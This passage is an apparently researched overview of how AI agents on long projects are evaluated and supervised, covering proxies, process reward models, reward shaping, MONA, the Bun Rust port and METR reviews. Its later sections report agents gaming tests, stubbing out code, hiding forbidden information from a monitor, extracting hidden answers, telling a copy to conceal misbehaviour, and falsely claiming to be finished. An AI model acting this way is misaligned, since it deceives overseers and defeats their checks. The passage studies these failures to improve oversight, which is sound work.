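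Reviewers can also agree with each other and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence note that if two committees both accepted the papers with the most references, they would agree perfectly and still choose badly. To test whether the 2014 reviewers had been right, Cortes and Lawrence looked up each paper's citation count seven years later and took its logarithm, so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Citations are a proxy for quality, since people may cite work because it is fashionable or easy to build on, but they show what other researchers went on to use.

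Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers also rated whether a paper might have a major impact, and for accepted papers those ratings predicted citations slightly better than the overall scores did, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated most strongly with citations, at 0.25, perhaps because it reflected how clearly the papers were written.

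Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Part of that difference would appear even if reviewers were equally good at both, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers any correlation. Suppose scores and citations correlate at 0.3 across all submissions, both follow a bell curve, and the conference accepts the top quarter by score. The correlation would then be about 0.22 among rejected papers, which matches what they found, and 0.15 among accepted papers. They found 0.05 among accepted papers, which is lower, but only by about twice its margin of error. So 0.3 is a reasonable rough estimate of how well expert scores predict a paper's later influence, though acceptance may have brought some papers more readers.

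### Can researchers tell which findings will hold up?

Predicting whether a published finding will replicate is a clearer task. A finding replicates if it appears again when another team repeats the study with new data. The economist Robin Hanson suggested letting people bet on scientific claims. In a prediction market, researchers trade a contract that pays out if the finding replicates. If the contract pays one dollar and trades at 70 cents, the price implies roughly a 70% chance that the finding will replicate.

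*Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* combines the results of four projects that forecast whether research findings would replicate. If a price above 50 counts as a prediction that a finding will replicate, the markets were right about 76 of 104 findings, or 73%. Surveys of researchers were right about 68 of 103, or 66%. The difference is too small to show that betting helped. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, analyse the same four projects and conclude that the scientific community has information about which findings will replicate.

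*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports on a larger programme called SCORE, in which researchers repeated studies behind 274 claims from those fields. By the main test, 55.1% of the claims held up. If findings in the market studies replicated at a similar rate, someone who predicted success every time would have been right a little over half the time, so 73% is a real but modest improvement. Replication itself isn't a perfectly clear standard, since thirteen ways of judging it gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

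Automated forecasts have a weaker record. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that SCORE's machine systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. A later public competition used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of the ten teams scored below 0.25 in the first round. In the second round, the best model from each of the 15 teams scored below 0.25, but picking each team's best model after seeing the results makes the forecasts look better than they were.

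All these forecasts are about whether a result is true. For a research direction, that matters less than whether it produces something useful, since a finding can replicate and still never be useful to anyone.

### How much does a weak proxy help?

Even a weak proxy can help someone choose among many candidates. Suppose a laboratory has *n* research proposals. Each has a true value *V*, which nobody can see, and a proxy score *P*, such as an expert's rating. Both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is *ρ*. On average, a proposal with score *P* has true value *ρP*. If the laboratory picks the proposal with the highest score, the expected true value is

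E[V of the winner] = ρ × E[highest of n scores].

For ten proposals, the highest score averages 1.54. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.3, the winner's expected true value is 0.3 × 1.54, or about 0.46. That expected value rises to 0.75 for 100 proposals and 0.97 for 1,000.

That is a real gain, but the winner will look much better than it is. About one proposal in 1,700 would score as high as the best of 1,000, while about one in six would match its expected true value. The winner still has about a 16% chance of being worse than the average proposal. Adding proposals also helps less than improving the proxy. Going from 10 to 1,000 proposals roughly doubles the expected gain, but so does raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 with only ten proposals.

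These figures assume a bell curve, under which a higher score always implies a higher expected true value. But some errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are far more common than a bell curve allows. If true value has no such tails, the very highest scores come mostly from enormous errors, and the top scorer's expected true value can fall towards the average as the number of candidates grows.

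For example, suppose one proposal in 1,000, on average, gets an enormous score regardless of its value, perhaps because it triggers a bug in the scoring program. Any such proposal wins, even though its expected true value is zero.

| Number of candidates | Expected true value of the winner, ordinary errors | The same, if one in 1,000 exploits a bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
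| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 0.00 |

The bug hardly matters when the search covers only ten candidates, and someone testing the proxy on a few dozen past proposals would probably never see it. But if there are 10,000 candidates, at least one almost certainly benefits from the bug, and the search does no better than picking at random.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies the same problem in training. Developers often add a penalty that grows as a model's behaviour moves away from that of the original model, to discourage it from exploiting errors in the reward. If the errors have heavy tails, the penalty may not work. For example, if a model behaves as before except that one answer in a million earns a reward of a billion, its average reward rises by 1,000 while its behaviour barely changes. The paper notes that training won't necessarily find such a solution. It also notes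 that a reward with an upper limit or light tails prevents this form of the problem. If the maximum reward is 100, one exploit in a million answers can add at most 0.0001 to the average. A limit gives less protection when a laboratory picks the proposal with the top score, because one that exploits a bug to reach the maximum will still win or tie.

### Why a proxy can stop working once an agent pursues it

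So far the proxy has only been used to choose among fixed candidates, but training an agent on a proxy changes what the agent produces. This is the main concern behind Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Suppose a paper's score depends partly on its quality and partly on how convincing it looks. In past papers, these may have been correlated because careful researchers also tended to present their work well. An agent rewarded for the score will learn to raise it in whichever way takes the least work. If it can gain a point with one hour spent on the paper's appearance or ten hours spent on the research, it will learn to work on the appearance. The past papers can show how strongly scores and quality were correlated, but not how easily an agent could raise the score without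 improving the research.

The agent can violate both assumptions of the surrogate index, surrogacy and comparability. In an example from Athey and colleagues, a company runs informative advertisements and learns that people who click on them are more likely to buy the product. A clickbait advertisement then gets many clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Measuring time on the website as well as clicks helps, because clickbait doesn't usually hold people's attention. But an agent rewarded for both has a reason to find something that raises both, even if it doesn't increase sales. The same could happen with an agent rewarded for citations during training, or an alignment research agent judged by a benchmark.

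The proxy should be tested on work the agent produced while pursuing it, by waiting for the real results and checking whether the proxy still agrees with them. Testing it on more old work can't replace this, because none of that work came from an agent trying to raise the score. The product's owner could run the test by keeping a random sample of launches going for the full year, whatever their early numbers, and replacing the proxy when it starts to fail. Sigerson and colleagues likewise conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment, though few platforms have enough of them to learn reliable proxies. Alignment research aimed at AI systems that don't exist yet has no completed cases to check against.

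## Can a long project be supervised step by step?

Process supervision requires scoring each step. The scorer can be a person, a fixed program or a process reward model, which is a model trained to score individual steps. A score can measure whether a step is correct or how likely the project is to succeed from there, and the two can differ.

### How developers build a model that scores steps

To score correctness, a developer collects attempts at a task and asks people to find the first serious mistake in each. The developer labels the steps before the mistake "correct" and the mistake "incorrect", and leaves out the later steps. The developer then trains a model to predict each step's label from the task and the work so far. Multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step is correct estimates the chance that the whole attempt is free of mistakes. For example, ten steps at 98% each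 give an 82% chance.

Human labels take a long time to produce. An engineer who spent one minute on each of the port's 200 actions would need more than three hours to label one attempt, and about 27 hours to label a group of eight attempts.

The cheaper method uses rollouts to label each step. The developer takes the work up to some step, has an agent finish the task from there several times, and records how often it succeeds. If six of eight rollouts succeed, the label is 0.75. If only two of eight succeed after the next step, that step probably harmed the work. A model trained on these labels plays much the same role as the critic in some credit-assignment methods.

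Rollouts suit mathematics, where a model can finish a solution in seconds and a program can check the answer. On long projects, the results still come late because every rollout has to reach a final result. Rollouts are also noisy. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, the difference reaches two standard errors only with about 800 rollouts from before the step and 800 from after it. For the product, assessing one decision would take 1,600 launches and a year's wait.

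People can't always supply the missing labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that, unlike in mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so researchers have to estimate the action's value from eventual outcomes. For example, opening an irrelevant file isn't an error the way 7 × 8 = 54 is.

### What step labels did for mathematics

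The early comparisons used school mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. They measured how often its final answer was wrong, and how often it reached a right answer with at least one wrong step. In each set-up the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with the help of a scoring model.

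| How the model learned | How researchers chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Scorer trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Scorer trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
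| Imitating human solutions | Scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising the steps hardly changed how often the model got the right answer, but it made the reasoning behind right answers much more reliable. Someone who checked only the answers would have missed most of the benefit. The results in the last two rows are too close to rank. Annotators disagreed enough that the 4.4% could be as low as 0.6% if both had to object to a step, or as high as 8.3% if one objection was enough.

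The scorer trained only on outcomes made predictions that agreed more closely with human step labels than with the outcome labels it had learned from, although Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to their problems. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly trains a model to write out its reasoning about a solution and predict whether the solution is right. The model is rewarded only for the prediction, but it also gets better at checking steps. The argument for this method assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome. That is reasonable for a mathematical solution, but less so for a product, which can be well built and still lose its customers.

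*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger study at OpenAI with harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, compared with 9,856 steps in the DeepMind study. A scorer based on GPT-4 and trained on those labels chose among many solutions to each problem, and it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat a scorer trained on final answers, and its lead grew when there were more solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the scorer trained on steps chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

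The two GPT-4 scorers were trained on different solutions, so part of the gap could have come from the data. To rule this out, Lightman and colleagues trained small scorers on identical solutions, with the large step scorer supplying the labels instead of human annotators. At every amount of data, scorers trained on step labels did better than those trained on labels for whole solutions. In another test, also with labels from the large scorer, training mostly on convincing wrong solutions instead of random ones cut the number of labels needed for the same performance by a factor of about 2.6.

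These results support step labels under favourable conditions. In the DeepMind study, annotators had a correct reference solution, but the researchers still discarded about 20% of the labels because an annotator often disagreed with others or a problem was ambiguous. Research projects have no reference solution. The OpenAI study also used the scorer only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of a form of Goodhart's law in which models trained directly on a process reward model's scores for each step can learn to exploit its systematic errors.

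### Step rewards for agents that use tools

Fixed rules can make a step scorer harder to exploit. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) extracts the parts of an agent's work that a program can check. For question answering, the program checks whether a cited passage appears in the source. For mathematics, it checks numerical equalities, and for code, it reruns the agent's own tests. The total process reward for an attempt is capped at 1, which limits how much the agent can earn by adding trivial equations.

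The first 50 training updates used only final outcomes, and later updates mixed in the process rewards. On questions that require facts from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 60.18% accuracy, compared with 57.73% under ordinary GRPO. The process rewards can also distinguish between attempts when all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, a case that would otherwise give GRPO no training signal.

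A gain of about 2.5 points is useful but small, and answering a question from a few documents is a much shorter task than a multi-day project. The critic in *From Outcomes to Steps* learned only from final results and produced gains of a similar size. Xu and colleagues also say that a passed check establishes only the property it tests. For example, an agent can quote a real passage accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

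*TACO* (2026) rewards tool use for progress instead of correctness. It probes the agent for an answer at two points in the task, scores each answer as if it were the final result, and uses the change in score as the reward. This works when a program can score an early answer as easily as a late one.

### How benchmarks score partial progress

Benchmarks for long tasks now give partial credit too. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 tasks in computing, science and professional work, with up to three hours for each. A scoring program rated the work from 0 to 1 every 30 minutes. In 30 of the tasks, the agent saw example inputs and outputs from a scientific or engineering program and had to write a program that behaved the same way. Six examples were public and three were hidden, and the scoring used six stages to convert partial success into points.

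On those 30 tasks, the average score was 0.221 under pass-or-fail marking and 0.653 on the ladder. The gap shows that many failed attempts made partial progress. Its size depends on how many points the ladder gives for the early stages, so a score of 0.65 doesn't mean 65% of the work is done. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average over all 77 tasks, 0.69, but scored at least 0.95 on only 37 of them.

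The checkpoints showed changes during the runs that a final score would have hidden. The average score rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end, and 42% of the successful runs first reached 0.95 after the first hour. Stopping weak runs after half an hour would therefore have ended many that later succeeded. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below an earlier checkpoint, mostly in games and puzzles, where a later action can ruin earlier work.

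The agents' own reports were a poor guide to their progress. GPT-6 Astra typically first claimed to be finished after seven minutes, and on tasks it never solved it claimed completion 24 times on average. Across all models, 92% of claims of completion came from runs that never passed. That percentage exaggerates how often a first claim is false, because the software told agents to continue after each failed check, so a single run could make dozens of claims. The agents' actions were little better as a guide. Runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower, but among the 800 runs that used all three hours and still failed, such signs didn't reliably show which had got furthest.

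The program that scored the checkpoints could do better because it had the hidden answers. Li and colleagues included a task only if a reference solution already earned full marks, so they could measure progress towards a known result. The owner of a new product has to decide what counts as halfway without a finished version to compare against.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Checkpoint rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour even when every checkpoint is accurate. In a 1998 experiment, researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle, rewarding it for moving towards the goal but not penalising it for moving away. It rode in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

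Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of progress reward that avoids this. The developer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each situation *s* looks. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where *γ*, the discount factor, is how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. With *γ* = 1, the agent gains whatever the potential gains and loses whatever it loses.

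Over a whole attempt, the intermediate potentials cancel. The extra rewards for going from *s_0* through *s_1* and so on to *s_T* add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(s_0) is left. That amount is the same for every strategy that starts from s_0, so their ranking doesn't change.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 when the port passes all its tests, and the developer adds 0.1 whenever a module goes from failing to passing. An agent that breaks and repairs one module 20 times gets 2, twice the reward for finishing. If the developer instead uses a potential of 0.1 for each passing module, breaking the module subtracts 0.1 and repairing it adds 0.1 back, so the agent gains nothing from repeating the cycle.

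Giving each bonus only once prevents the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing the port if it builds a demonstration version first, and a 70% chance if it skips the demonstration. A one-time bonus of 0.2 for the demonstration makes the first route worth 0.8 and the second 0.7, so the agent learns to take the worse route. Under potential-based shaping, the agent receives 0.2 when it finishes the demonstration and loses the 0.2 when the project ends, so the routes are again worth 0.6 and 0.7.

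Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment. Without knowing more about the task, a developer can't rule out that another form will make a worse strategy look best. An ordinary checkpoint reward might still work well, but someone has to check this for each project.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate for the guarantee to hold. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that, for several learning methods, adding this reward has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of what its actions are worth. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the agent has to unlearn if it is bad. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a set of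 lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen gives an example where an agent has to collect four flags in order, as checkpoints, and then reach a goal. The potential is minus the estimated number of steps remaining.

Potential-based shaping changes the total reward of every attempt from the same start by the same amount, so with methods such as GRPO, eight failed ports still tie and the model still learns nothing from them. To separate the failures, the developer has to let them keep some credit at the end, which gives up the guarantee. *TACO* has this difficulty. Its reward has the form of a potential difference, but it applies the reward to whole attempts in a group, so it describes the theorem as an argument for the design, not as a guarantee about the trained agent.

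Giving partial credit for failed work can change what the agent learns. Suppose a software port passes 90% of its tests and can't be improved without a redesign, which has an 80% chance of a full pass and a 20% chance of producing nothing. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the agent gets 0.9 for stopping and an average of 0.8 for the redesign, so it learns to stop. If only a full pass earns a reward, stopping earns 0 and the redesign still averages 0.8, so the agent learns to attempt the redesign.

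### Replacing the outcome with a forecast

Potential-based shaping preserves the agent's original goal, including any flaw in it. An agent rewarded for customers who remain in the fourth week would still learn to hide the cancellation page, and a good potential would help it learn this sooner. In the Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) instead remove later outcomes from the training of each step.

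In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step *t* that leads to the highest expected total of

r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T,

leaving out discounting. MONA uses only

r_t + A_t,

where *r_t* is the immediate reward and *A_t* is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help the rest of the project. The agent can still carry out long plans, because the overseer can approve the first step of one. But an action never earns reward because of what it later led to. Training also doesn't have to wait for the final result.

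MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through several steps that work only in combination. For example, an early step might weaken a test that a later step has to pass. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing from weakening the test unless the overseer approves of that step when it happens. The overseer doesn't need to recognise the trick, as long as the step that sets it up doesn't look especially useful.

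Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, giving both methods the same step rewards. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. Its code passed them but did badly on better, hidden tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did better on the hidden tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.

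In the second environment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary whether to accept it. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor hardly ever penalised this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

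The third environment was a grid in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The task ends when the camera detects a box going in. With a long enough planning horizon, an agent trained without MONA learned to block the camera with one box and earn reward for both, but MONA's agent didn't. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's forecasts, MONA's agent did the task less reliably. Letting it plan a few steps ahead restored good performance without leading it to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) later reproduced the contrast between the two methods in this environment.

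The researchers designed these environments to contain a trick, and the two with language models had only two steps. A fourth environment, in which agents could collude in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training didn't settle on collusion either. The results show that MONA can work as the argument predicts, but they don't show how often multi-step tricks arise in real projects or how well the method would work over hundreds of steps.

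MONA also depends on where the forecast comes from. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion with a rollout, in which a fixed copy of the model made the decision and the result served as the approval. The agent learned to hide nationality in the summary again, because doing so improved the copy's decisions. Rollouts are the usual way to get step labels with little effort, so the easiest way to build a process reward model removes the protection that MONA offers. The approval has to depend on whether a step looks good to the overseer, not on what happened after it.

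An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies whose merit the overseer doesn't see. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a move that first looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have predicted a bad result from it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would find the best strategy if the forecasts were perfect. If the forecast is how well an expert would do from that point, MONA does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can usually still detect tricks and correct them.

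MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit within one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that prints the answers the tests expect. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. The overseer of the product would probably recognise that hiding the cancellation page was a bad idea. But an expert judging a research direction has to guess how the work will turn out, and training would teach the agent any errors in that guess.

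### What a checker leaves behind

Even a reviewer who misses some errors can make a long project much more reliable. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious error. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each error, and the agent fixes every error caught, the chance that an error remains in a given step falls to 1%. The chance that at least one remains in the project is then 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%.

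A second checker could reduce this further, but only if it catches errors that the first one misses.

| Checking | Chance that a serious error survives |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| One checker that catches 80% of errors | 18% |
| A second that catches 80% of what the first missed | 4% |
| A second that misses the same errors as the first | 18% |

Two copies of one model, or two engineers who learned their habits from the same manager, may be closer to the last row than to the one above it. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that if developers train and evaluate an agent with measures that share assumptions about progress, training and evaluation can both miss the same failures, so a good evaluation result gives little reassurance.

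Training an agent on the checker's verdicts can make the checker less useful. Suppose that of the 5% error rate, 4 percentage points are errors the checker can detect and 1 point is errors it can't. If training removes all the detectable errors, the project still has an 18% chance of a serious error. If the agent instead learns to replace detectable errors with undetectable ones, the chance stays at 64%. The checker finds nothing in either case, so its record doesn't show which one happened.

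The calculation also assumes that every failure is an error in some step. In the test-writing experiment, each easy test was correct, and the harm came from combining these tests with code written to pass them. A project's whole direction can also be wrong. A team could spend years carefully trying to measure the luminiferous aether, which does not exist, without making a calculation error.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a project's direction is sound, regardless of how the steps go. Without a checker, the chance that the direction is right and no serious error survives is 0.5 × 36%, or 18%. The 80% checker raises it to 41%, and a perfect one would raise it only to 50%. To do better, the overseer has to judge the direction before the project starts. That requires forecasting the late result, and checking the steps was supposed to make such a forecast unnecessary.

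## How far can tests and reviewers be trusted on a finished multi-day project?

Bun is a large program that runs software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026, its creator, Sumner, used AI agents to rewrite it in another programming language, Rust, in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He therefore had an interest in a good result, but his account describes in detail what went wrong.

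### What Bun's tests could settle

A port is unusually easy to check because the old program defines what the new one should do. Bun's old version was written in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer, and the new one is in Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors before a program runs. Bun's developers had written the test suite in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. The suite makes 1.0 to 1.4 million checks on each operating system.

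Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 source files before starting on the rest. At peak, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel. One copy wrote a piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the code but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors that the compiler had missed, including one where the program freed memory that another component was still using.

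The agents still took shortcuts. When Sumner asked them to make everything compile, they replaced functions that didn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and within a few hours this behaviour stopped. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. On 14 May the whole suite passed on all six platforms. He checked that the tests were really running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

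One test failed because the program had improved. The test passed only if Bun rejected a file nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory per level and could read the file. A failed test doesn't show by itself whether the program got better or worse, so someone has to find out why it failed.

The passing tests showed that the port matched the old version in every case they covered. They showed much less about other cases, because the agents had kept changing the code until every test passed.

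### What only later use could settle

Eight weeks after the port, Sumner counted 19 known regressions (things that had worked before the port and failed after it), all of which his team had fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line both recorded a file and checked that Bun had recorded it correctly. Zig runs such a check in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent that the agents chose is left out of the version that users receive, so that version no longer recorded the file. As a result, a feature that reloads web pages during development broke in some cases, although it still worked in the debugging version.

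A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line would see a faithful translation here. That may be why two or more reviewers didn't catch the error, and another copy of the same model might well have missed it too.

Another regression came from unfinished work. An agent put in a temporary number, with a comment that a later stage would supply the real one, but the temporary number stayed. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the new limit, though presumably no test did.

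Developers can replace some of the waiting with computation and find some of these faults earlier. After accepting the port, Bun's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also set up a program that keeps feeding varied input to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. By July the program had run those parts 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed fixes. This kind of testing works best for faults that make a program crash, since nobody has to judge whether a crash is a fault.

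Other evidence came from real use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer, inspected his own copy of the tool and found the version number of an unreleased Bun version and the names of 563 Rust source files. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change otherwise. The new version also fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. In one of Sumner's tests, building the same project 2,000 times used 609 MB of memory, down from 6,745 MB.

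These are strong results, but the port was meant to make Bun more stable in the long run, and eight weeks is a short trial. Nobody can know yet how easily people will maintain 780,000 lines of Rust that agents wrote. Sumner says the new code feels very similar to the old, but one would expect that from a literal translation, and his team still plans to rewrite it gradually in more natural Rust.

### Code that passes its tests and still isn't acceptable

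A port keeps the old program's design. In most software work, the agent also has to decide how to organise the code, and tests rarely measure whether other people can read that code or build on it. METR has twice compared automatic tests with human review.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task. The agent's work passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. The researchers excluded several attempts in which the agent found the human solution online.

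METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to use. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so this is limited evidence about work that passes. Even if half of all test-passing changes were acceptable, four in a row would be unacceptable about 6% of the time. The faults are more informative. All four test-passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the main function wrong. The staff estimated that each would take about 26 minutes to repair, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original work. Even an unacceptable change might therefore save much of the time, if reading it doesn't take too long.

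In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers decide which proposed changes, called pull requests or PRs, a project accepts, or merges. The three projects are among those in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects, where a program marks each solution by running tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

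The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automatic test scores. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have failed review. Some had only poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem.

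The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had already accepted, so a single reviewer's verdict is noisy, as it was for NeurIPS papers. Many of the rejections concerned final details, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject some good changes at random but never accept a bad one. If they instead accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 34% means that about 41% of the changes are good, so the adjusted score of 50% is too high. The adjusted scores could also be too low, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes and accepted them for that reason, which would make the 68% too high.

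The time horizon also depends heavily on the choice of standard. On these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by automatic tests and 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. Both figures are rough because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths. The gap between tests and maintainers seemed to widen over time, but that result depended on which models METR included.

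METR doesn't conclude that the models can't produce acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a change after maintainers comment on it, and better instructions might prevent many of the faults. The problems were also small, with human solutions changing only about 17 lines on average. The 24-point gap is therefore good evidence that passing tests isn't enough, but a poor estimate of how often a current model's multi-day project would fail review.

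Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that tests taken from a pull request can be too strict, because their author wrote them to check one particular change. METR found this problem in only one of 27 cases, but it hadn't chosen those cases at random.

### When an agent cheats or oversells

An agent can also pass a test through reward hacking. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, the model's early submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR therefore calculated the horizon in three ways.

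| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | none reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models.

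The estimates differ so much partly because excluding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of equal length, solves three as intended, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes the four attempts with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. On METR's success curve with *b* = 1, the horizon would be 0.43, 1 or 2.3 times the length of those tasks. If success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so that *b* = 0.5, the highest estimate is about 30 times the lowest.

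Counting cheating as failure could underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks properly if no exploit had been available. Counting it as success would mislead anyone who wants working software. The 11.3-hour figure could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success.

OpenAI also reported incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed such behaviour, but warned that a later model that seems to misbehave much less may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, and METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

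An agent can mislead a reviewer without tampering with the tests. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, writes in the 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that current systems oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and stop early, claiming to have finished when they clearly haven't. He sees this mostly on larger or harder tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

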